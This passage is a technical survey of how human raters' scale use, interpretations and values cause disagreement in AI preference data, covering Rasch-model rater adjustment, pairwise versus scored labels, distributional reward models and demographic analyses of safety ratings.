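The method requires a record of who gave each label. MultiPref, one of the study's two datasets, identifies its raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list in place of a rater ID, which they acknowledge may make the reliability estimates noisier. Even with complete records, these methods would give a careful rater with an unusual view the same low weight as a careless one, because they measure reliability by closeness to the consensus.

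Ghafouri and colleagues tested a way to filter raters without relying on consensus. Among people rating the harmfulness of prompts, they removed those whose own ratings were highly inconsistent. With small groups of raters, this changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It also raised the average harm rating, because the inconsistent raters tended to be more permissive. If their inconsistency had been random error around a shared judgment, removing them would have made the averages steadier without pushing them in one direction. The researchers leave open whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

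## The case for modelling each rater's use of the scale

Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but it does little to correct for a rater who scores every response a point lower than others would. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological testing, have dealt with this problem for decades, because a student's essay may go to a strict examiner or a lenient one. They estimate how each examiner uses the scale and adjust the marks to compensate. In their view, much of the disagreement in preference data comes from raters using the scale differently, and developers should correct for this before asking whether raters disagree about quality.

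### Severity and centrality

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two effects that psychometricians often measure. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to score lower than others whatever the response, and leniency is the opposite. *Centrality* is a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale, for example by using only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some raters instead favour the two ends.

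They expect these effects to matter more in AI than in exams. Testing companies employ large pools of trained examiners, many of whom do the work for years, and some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI developers often hire smaller groups through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects, so a few unusual raters can noticeably shift the labels.

The word "severity" can mean opposite things on scales where a high score is bad. *VetScore* (2026), which models people's ratings of the potential harm in claims about animal health, uses it to mean sensitivity to harm. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) describe hate speech raters as severe if they are reluctant to call a comment hateful. The second usage fits the definition above, since those raters give lower scores.

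A difference in severity can make agreement look poor even when two raters judge the relative quality of the responses identically. Suppose Ana scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Ben scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the replies in the same order and put the same distances between them, yet their interval alpha is 0.71 and their nominal alpha is −0.12. Interval alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 because the squared difference between their scores is 1 for every reply, while two scores drawn from all eight have an average squared difference of 3.43. Nominal alpha is negative because Ana and Ben never give a reply the same score, and random scoring would produce a few matches. If the scale is longer and Ben scores two points higher than Ana (3, 4, 5 and 6), interval alpha falls to 0.22.

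This penalty is right if the project uses the scores as they stand. A developer who keeps only replies scored 4 or above would keep one of the four replies using Ana's scores and two using Ben's. Regression has the same problem when strict and lenient raters score different replies. The penalty is misleading if the project uses only the order of each rater's scores, for example by turning them into pairwise choices before training. Ana and Ben agree on all six pairs, however large the shift between their scores.

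Centrality is the more harmful of the two, but alpha doesn't distinguish them. Suppose one rater scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Cara scores them 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their interval alpha is 0.70, almost the same as Ana and Ben's. But Cara has tied three of the ten pairs of replies, and no adjustment to her scores can recover the order of the replies she gave a 3.

### The many-facet Rasch model

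The standard tool for estimating these effects is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It extends an older model for exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. That older model has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with the exam question in place of the opposing response. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version of the extended model:

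$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j*, judging response *n* on criterion *i*, gives it a score of *k* rather than the next score down. On the right side,

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response;
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, since high scores may be harder to get for accuracy than for fluency;
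- $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity;
- $\tau_{jk}$ is a threshold, which says how much it takes for this rater to go from *k* − 1 to *k*.

For example, a reply might have a quality of 1 and be rated on a criterion with a difficulty of 0, using a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A strict rater has a severity of 1 and a lenient rater has a severity of −1. For the step from 3 to 4, the strict rater's log-odds are 1 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a 3 is more likely than a 4. The lenient rater's log-odds are 1.5, so a 4 is about four and a half times as likely as a 3. The same calculation for all the steps gives the first two rows of this table.

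| Rater | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 24% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Lenient | 8% | 35% | 57% | 4.5 |
| Lenient, with thresholds twice as far apart | 21% | 57% | 21% | 4.0 |

The third row shows how the model represents centrality. This rater is as lenient as the second, but the thresholds are further apart, which makes extreme scores less likely. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

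In practice the qualities and severities are unknown, so a program estimates them by searching for the values that make the recorded scores most likely. A 3 from a strict rater then counts as evidence of higher quality than a 3 from a lenient one.

The model also has a close connection with pairwise choices. Suppose a rater gives two replies, A and B, neighbouring scores on the same criterion, say a 3 and a 4. According to the model, the probability that A got the 4 is

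$$\frac{P(A=4)\,P(B=3)}{P(A=4)\,P(B=3)+P(A=3)\,P(B=4)} = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The rater's severity and thresholds cancel out, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model. So if the Rasch model is right, comparing two scores from the same rater removes severity, and we don't need to estimate it.

Sachdeva and Boudol stress that researchers in the Rasch tradition don't adjust the model to suit the data. These researchers require a scale to work the same way whichever raters use it, and they take a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the assumption that the scale measures a single quality. Among other things, they check that each threshold is higher than the one before. If the threshold for a 4 is below the threshold for a 3, there is no level of quality at which a 3 is the most likely score, so the raters aren't using 3 as a step between 2 and 4.

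The data came from the *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments. To get a scale that worked for the human raters, the analysis merged answer options on eight of the ten questions and reduced five of those to yes or no. When nine AI models answered the same questions, the thresholds for the question about violence were out of order even though Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758. Raters can evidently agree quite well even when the steps of the scale don't mean what the instructions intend.

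The model also treats some aspects of how raters use the scale as fixed. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), the usual forms assume, among other things, that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally strict with every response and throughout a batch. Newer versions relax some of these assumptions, but each relaxation adds quantities to estimate from the same ratings.

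### Why raters must share some responses

Suppose Ana scores 50 replies and averages 3.8, while Ben scores 50 different replies and averages 3.1. Ben may be stricter, or the replies he scored may have been worse. The model can't separate these explanations, even with more data of the same kind, because raising Ben's severity and the quality of all his replies by the same amount leaves every predicted score unchanged.

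Replies that both Ana and Ben score help the model estimate the gap in severity between them. If the difference between their scores for the same reply varies around that gap with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the estimated gap is half a point with four shared replies and 0.2 with 25. The model can also compare Ana with Ben indirectly if Cara has scored some replies in common with each of them, though the errors of the two comparisons add up.

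Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, but warn that this isn't enough if a group of raters shares no responses with the other raters. To address this problem in the hate speech corpus, more than 200 people rated each of 70 comments, and those comments became the basis of its scale. Assigning responses at random is a partial substitute for this overlap, since large random batches have about the same average quality. All these methods require a record of who gave each score.

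### What changes after adjustment

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI to compare summarization systems. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 639 articles and 19 sources of summaries, including language models trained in several ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

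Agreement was modest, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because raters often gave a 7. For accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time. The fitted models also showed clear differences between raters, with three consistently lenient and three mostly strict. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

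Adjusting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems. By plain averages, the top two AI systems, T5 and then another model, were both trained on examples without human feedback, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two human-feedback models ranked above all the other systems and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the raters who scored the top model were strict and tended to give middling scores, and conclude that plain averages had misrepresented the systems.

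However, there are good reasons to doubt the new ranking. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, so there was little direct evidence of which raters were strict. The researchers also had to fit a separate model for each system, because they couldn't estimate a joint model with the system as an extra term. With separate fits, a rater's estimated severity can change from one system to the next, and the systems' quality scales may not share a zero point. Some of the change in ranking also didn't depend on adjusting for raters, since a simpler model with no rater terms had already moved the best human-feedback model from third to second.

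The size of the change is also surprising because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on. A strict rater who does this lowers all 19 averages alike, which should hardly affect the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems fair. The data also come from an evaluation of finished systems, so the study doesn't show that adjusted scores would train a better reward model.

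When every rater scores every response on every criterion, adjusting for severity with a Rasch model ranks the responses in the same order as their plain averages, because the responses with the highest totals also get the highest estimated quality. Adjustment can improve the order only when different raters score different responses. Preference data is usually collected this way, but it then tends to have little of the overlap between raters needed to estimate severity.

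Severity also leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that eight people had scored from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Even after accounting for each summary's quality, each rater's severity and each criterion's difficulty, the model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 points. The errors tended to be larger for coherence than for relevance. Some of the error probably comes from the model rather than from disagreement between people, because the model gives each summary one quality for all four criteria and so can't fit a fluent but irrelevant summary well.

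Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested a simpler correction on an actual reward model, using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries scored AI responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a straight line from the reward model's output to that person's scores. The line's height reflects the person's leniency, and its slope reflects how much of the scale they use. Raters don't need to have scored the same responses, because each person's scores are compared with the same reward model's predictions. However, if the reward model underrates the kind of response one person tends to see, that person will appear lenient.

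A line based on a few scores is unreliable, so Raj pulls each one towards the average line. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters (it has nothing to do with the thresholds above) and *V* is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. Suppose leniency varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single scores vary around a person's line with a standard deviation of 20. Four scores give a *V* of 400/4, or 100, and a weight of one half, so someone who seems to be 12 points too generous gets a correction of 6. With 16 scores the weight is 0.8 and the correction is 9.6.

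The typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody. Fitting separate lines reduced it to 23.7, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6%. Predictions of harm ratings in another dataset improved by 9.7%. Differences in scale use accounted for about a sixth of the PRISM reward model's squared error. Much of the gain came from knowing how generous each person was, since part of it remained after Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs so that they carried no information. The method isn't dependable with every reward model. Errors grew on two of three Llama-type models that Raj had trained to predict coherence.

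The correction left the reward model's accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68%. Raj shows that this has to happen, because moving a rater's line up or down, or changing its slope without reversing its sign, can't alter which of two responses gets the higher number. A developer who uses a reward model only to pick the best of several responses therefore gains nothing from the correction. It can help only where the size of the reward matters, as in many forms of reinforcement learning.

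### Raters without a common scale

A Rasch model lets raters differ in how they turn quality into scores, but it assumes that they all perceive the same quality. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is wrong for safety, where people's experience affects how serious a violation seems to them. They object that item response models, including the Rasch model, project everyone's perceptions onto one scale and treat whatever doesn't fit as error.

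In their account, an item has some underlying severity *V*, meaning here the seriousness of the violation rather than the strictness of a rater. Rater *j* perceives it as $V^j = f_j(V)$, and then responds with a score of at least *k* with probability

$$P(S \ge k \mid V^j) = M_{jk}(V^j)$$

Each rater has their own perception function $f_j$ and response functions $M_{jk}$. The only requirement on $M_{jk}$ is that a more serious perceived violation never makes a high score less likely. This assumption is too weak to calculate a corrected score for an item, so Mishra and colleagues measure how well a rater's scores respond to differences in seriousness, using a yes-or-no reference for whether each item is unsafe. The reference comes either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the rest of the crowd.

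The first of their two measures, *monotonic precision area*, tests whether each step up the scale means more danger. It uses the share of items at each score, from 0 to 4, that are unsafe according to the reference. Suppose these shares are 5%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% for one rater, and 5%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90% for another, whose middle scores are interchangeable. The measure adds up the rises in these shares from one score to the next, penalizes falls, and divides by the largest possible total. The first rater gets 0.73 and the second gets 0.57.

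The second measure, *weighted recall area*, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores strictly higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is low for a rater who gives nearly everything a 2.

The first measure gives its highest value to a rater whose 0s and 1s are all safe and whose 2s, 3s and 4s are all unsafe, even though the reference shows no difference between that rater's top three scores. A rater whose share of unsafe items rises evenly from 0% at the lowest score to 100% at the highest gets only 0.83. This happens because the measure checks a five-point scale against a yes-or-no reference, so it is only a rough guide to how well a rater makes fine distinctions.

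Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to a dataset of AI-generated images, grouping the crowd raters by ethnicity, age and gender and usually taking each group's most common score. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision when measured against the guideline-based reference, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. Black groups scored lowest on both measures when the rest of the crowd was the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss what historically marginalized groups see, and that the guidelines may capture it better.

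The results also depended on the kind of violation. Raters as a whole followed the guidelines less closely on bias than on sexual or violent content. Latinx raters had the lowest responsiveness for sexual content, but Latinx and Black raters had the highest for bias. In a second dataset, of comments rated for toxicity, groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores.

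A single severity estimate for each group would have hidden these patterns, because a group can follow the reference closely on one kind of harm and loosely on another. But low responsiveness means only that a group's scores don't track the chosen reference, and the Black groups' position changed with the reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, and recommend looking at the items on which a group departs from the reference. But they also suggest selecting the most responsive raters *within* every group, which carries a milder form of the same risk.

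The Rasch model produces an adjusted score for each response, which a developer can train on, but it assumes that all raters perceive the same quality. Responsiveness measures can show that this assumption is wrong, but they don't provide a replacement score.

### Do pairwise choices solve the problem?

Scores can carry some information beyond the order of each person's responses, even when people's scales are distorted in unknown ways. Many researchers avoid the problem of distorted scales by using only the order, and *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes why the order may seem to be the only thing worth keeping. Suppose a strict reviewer would give two papers a 1 and a 2, a lenient reviewer would give them a 4 and a 5, and a coin toss decides who reviews which. Half the time the better paper gets a 2 and the other gets a 4, and half the time the better paper gets a 5 and the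 other gets a 1. The gap is larger when the better paper scores higher, so someone who trusts large gaps more than small ones will choose correctly more than half the time, even though each reviewer scored only one paper.

Still, pairwise choices do remove severity, and the differences they remove can be large. In the study of Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts scored paintings from 1 to 5 and then compared the same paintings in pairs. Before scoring, they studied reference paintings for each score, which they could consult again at any time. Even so, their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. (Three panels of five experts judged different kinds of painting, so some of this variation may come from the paintings.)

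The experts agreed more when they compared paintings directly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373 for their direct choices and 0.309 for the choices implied by their scores on the same pairs. Removing severity can't explain this improvement, because each implied choice compares two scores by the same expert, which already cancels out severity. A likelier reason is that a five-point scale forces experts to give the same score to paintings they can tell apart. They also did the comparisons second, when they knew the paintings better. Alpha stayed below 0.4 either way, so differences in severity can't be the main reason these experts disagreed.

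Comparisons also took much longer, about 108 hours in total against 7 for the scores. They can't place a landscape and a flower painting on the same scale if nobody compares the two. The study therefore used comparisons to order the paintings, and used a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to fix the scale from 1 to 5.

Changing the format may change which preference is recorded, as well as how raters use numbers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same AI responses, and compared the two on 500 pairs. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in about 59% of cases. Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and the two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of cases.

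Ordinary disagreement between people could explain a lot of this, though Bansal and colleagues treat it as evidence that people judge differently in the two formats. Switching formats seems to change the verdict about as much as asking another person does. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people on pairwise choices, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same rule, the two formats agree about 63% of the time.

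Other results in the study do point to an effect of format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and one on pairwise choices, both from an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. In one case where people explained their judgments, a dense reply won the direct comparison but got a low score for being dense. People apparently notice different qualities when they compare two replies side by side than when they score them.

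Wang and colleagues found a much closer match in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the same raters scored both responses and then immediately compared them. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference was 0.90. That figure comes after averaging and filtering, and people who have just given one reply a 4 and another a 2 will try to be consistent.

The same setup helps explain why regression and Bradley–Terry models trained on this data did about equally well on RewardBench. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt, so a strict rater lowered both scores. RewardBench only tests which of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher reward, so rater severity had little chance to hurt the results. The models' similar scores are therefore weak evidence that regression would work well on a dataset in which strict and lenient raters score different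 responses to the same prompt. Combining the two kinds of judgment, by starting Bradley–Terry training from the finished regression model, raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, and further adjusting the weights raised it to 94.1.

Differences in scale use matter again when raters say *how much* better one response is, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from strength of preference, therefore compares these labels only within the same rater. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare tasks, adds an offset and a slope for each clinician to a Bradley–Terry model, and limits both to preserve most of the differences between clinicians. The labels are still informative, since an audit of HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*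 (2026) found that strength of preference helps predict whether another rater will choose the same response, though it did not establish that the steps between the labels are equal.

Pairwise choices don't remove differences in what raters value. In the serial killer example, raters who put safety first and raters who put helpfulness first choose different replies however they use the scale. The two groups are ranking the replies on different qualities, so neither is being strict or lenient, and no offset or slope would make them agree. In a Rasch model, their difference would show up as poor fit.

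## The case that disagreement and inconsistency carry meaning

Two groups of researchers conclude, for nearly opposite reasons, that much of the disagreement between raters is not random error. One group holds that raters mostly mean what they say and disagree because people differ or the question was unclear. The other doubts that every answer expresses a preference.

### What raters disagree about

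*Diverging Preferences* provides the most detailed evidence for real differences. It uses the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released only with combined labels. For MultiPref, 189 people judged about 10,000 pairs, with four raters per pair. They marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the gap between the helpfulness scores the rater gave the two responses, counting a gap of two or more points as a significant preference. They kept the ratings that HelpSteer2's own filtering removes. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, compared with 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores after filtering.

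The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These percentages alone don't rule out the random-error view, because four raters who each pick the better response 83% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would not be unanimous on 52% of pairs.

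The argument rests on the causes of the disagreements. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then assigned these causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset, often giving a pair more than one.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
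| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Many of the examples look like differences of taste. When a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53. Other disagreements come from unclear requests. When a user tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other displays a command prompt. In a comply-or-refuse case, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses, and the other calls it a fascinating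 question and starts to answer. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals divided its raters much more often.

The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. However, they inferred these causes from the responses without asking the raters. They also categorized only the pairs that raters disagreed on, so length may differ just as often in pairs on which everyone agreed. The researchers agreed only modestly with each other about the causes. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets of causes, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, and the HelpSteer2 value is below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. The general conclusion is still plausible, because Yeh and colleagues asked raters for their reasons and found hardly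 any plain mistakes among disagreements between careful raters.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Some raters disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user says they have just lost their job. One reply explains how unemployment benefits work, and another is kind and asks how they are coping. Two raters could agree about what each reply offers and still prefer different replies.

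When the same question measures different things in different people, psychometricians call it a failure of measurement invariance. Asking again doesn't reveal the problem, since each rater will interpret the question the same way every time. Researchers have to interview raters, or test whether groups who judge most items alike disagree on particular ones. They need to distinguish different interpretations from different values because the remedies differ. A developer might adapt the assistant to different users if raters have different values, but should rewrite the instructions if raters have only read them differently, for example by asking separately whether a response is accurate, complete and clear.

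Disagreement about what "helpful" means is hard to separate from disagreement about values, because what a person counts as helpful may itself be one of their values. Someone who thinks comfort matters more than information will still think so after reading a stricter definition. The definition may change which response they choose, but their labels then record the developer's idea of helpfulness. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave raters no guidelines about what makes a response good, so that people could apply their own standards. They also asked raters to score the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Whether a response should reflect the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people differ even about whether an assistant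 should share their values.

### How reward models handle contested pairs

If contested pairs reflect sincere differences between raters, a reward model should give the two responses similar rewards, or at least a smaller gap than it gives to pairs on which everyone agrees. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. One version was trained on majority labels, and another on every rater's label separately. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured on held-out pairs.

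| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Mostly ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

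The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On MultiPref, they were most confident on pairs where raters had significant preferences in both directions.

Majority voting causes part of the problem, because it records a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote the same way. Training on every label restores that information and did make the models less confident. On MultiPref, the average probability over all test pairs fell from 0.762 to 0.647, almost exactly the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicted correctly (0.648). The model's confidence was then about right on average, but it still couldn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. For a new pair, a model has to rely on general features that raters usually prefer, and those features may be just as pronounced in a contested pair.

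A single number also can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half hate. The proposed alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts how people's judgments will spread out. In one version, called Mean-Var, the reward for each response is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses is then

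$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

A rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, the researchers set ρ according to how many raters called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring the predicted share of each verdict close to the actual share.

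Suppose the average difference in reward is 1 for two pairs, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other.

| Standard deviation | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

A model that predicts only the average score would treat two pairs of responses alike if the gap between the means were the same in each. The Mean-Var model also predicts the spread of scores, and flags a pair as contested when the spread is large compared with that gap. Another version predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to get both 1s and 5s.

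The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher score for being contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. When a small reward gap was used as the sign of a contested pair, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and Nemotron 70B, a much larger published reward model, scored 0.400. Mean-Var reached 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 above the better Bradley–Terry model, and predicted preferences just as accurately. The five-score version reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but predicted preferences slightly less accurately.

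Part of that improvement is due to the older models doing worse than guessing. With an AUROC of 0.615, the model still ranks a pair that raters agreed on as more contested than one they disagreed on 38.5% of the time. That is good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but not for deciding what to do with any particular pair.

AI judges, which many developers use to compare finished assistants, have the same weakness. A judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. In contested pairs where one response complied and the other refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer with a cautious refusal policy would therefore lose points on questions that had no agreed answer. The researchers suggest leaving such prompts out of general evaluations for this reason.

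### Disagreement within and between groups

Three or four raters per item are too few to show whether a split follows any social pattern. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 raters' judgments, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

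The majority verdict of 104 raters differed from the label of the company's trust and safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Independent mistakes should rarely change the majority verdict of so many raters. The imbalance also suggests that the crowd had a different standard, or regularly missed violations that the experts knew to look for.

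The rule for combining answers does amplify individual mistakes, though. If a rater wrongly clicks "yes" on 1% of questions, and the mistakes are independent, that rater will label 15% of safe conversations unsafe.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a test of whether disagreement is related to group membership. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group and a similar coefficient that compares only members with non-members. The *group association index* is the first divided by the second. An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. An index above 1 suggests a shared group perspective, and one below 1 means members agree more with outsiders.

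Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, but each rater here contributes 350 judgments. The researchers instead shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, keeping each rater's judgments the same, and recalculate the index after each shuffle. If the shuffled groups rarely produce an index as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference in the DICES data, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did.

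| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All these indices are significant at the 5% level, but only the one for White men remains so after correcting for the number of groups tested, and it is based on nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's cohesion to a strong tendency to answer "safe", by nearly three to one, so some of it may be shared leniency. The low values in the middle columns are more informative than the indices. Even in the most cohesive group, alpha is only 0.238, so people of the same ethnicity and gender disagreed with each other almost as much as they disagreed with everyone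 else.

Differences were clearer in a larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged how offensive social media posts were. Six of the eight regions had a significant index above 1, and three of those remained significant after the correction. The highest index, 2.2, was for people over 50 from the Chinese cultural sphere. It is the ratio of two small numbers, 0.137 and 0.061, so the index is high even though the level of agreement is low.

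*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and collected details of each person's background, moral values and personality. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% including combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27.3%.

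Raters' backgrounds therefore have a real but small influence on their safety judgments. A developer who recruits one rater from each demographic group will capture little of the variety in people's views, and a model that predicts someone's judgment from their demographics will often be wrong. Much of the disagreement is between individuals. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish sincere differences in belief from careless work or badly designed questions.

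### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues think much of this remaining variation may have nothing to do with values. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People who have no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

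They divide raters' answers into four types, with examples from PRISM in which one person scored the same response more than once.

| Type of answer | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-attitude*: the rater has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| *Constructed preference*: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
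| *Measurement artifact*: the rater misreads the response or the task | A reply that merely repeats the user's words gets 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| *Genuine preference*: the rater has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply that condemns anyone who leads an insurrection gets 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent differences between people |

They found 44 such cases in PRISM, with scores 15 to 90 points apart and an average gap of 35. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

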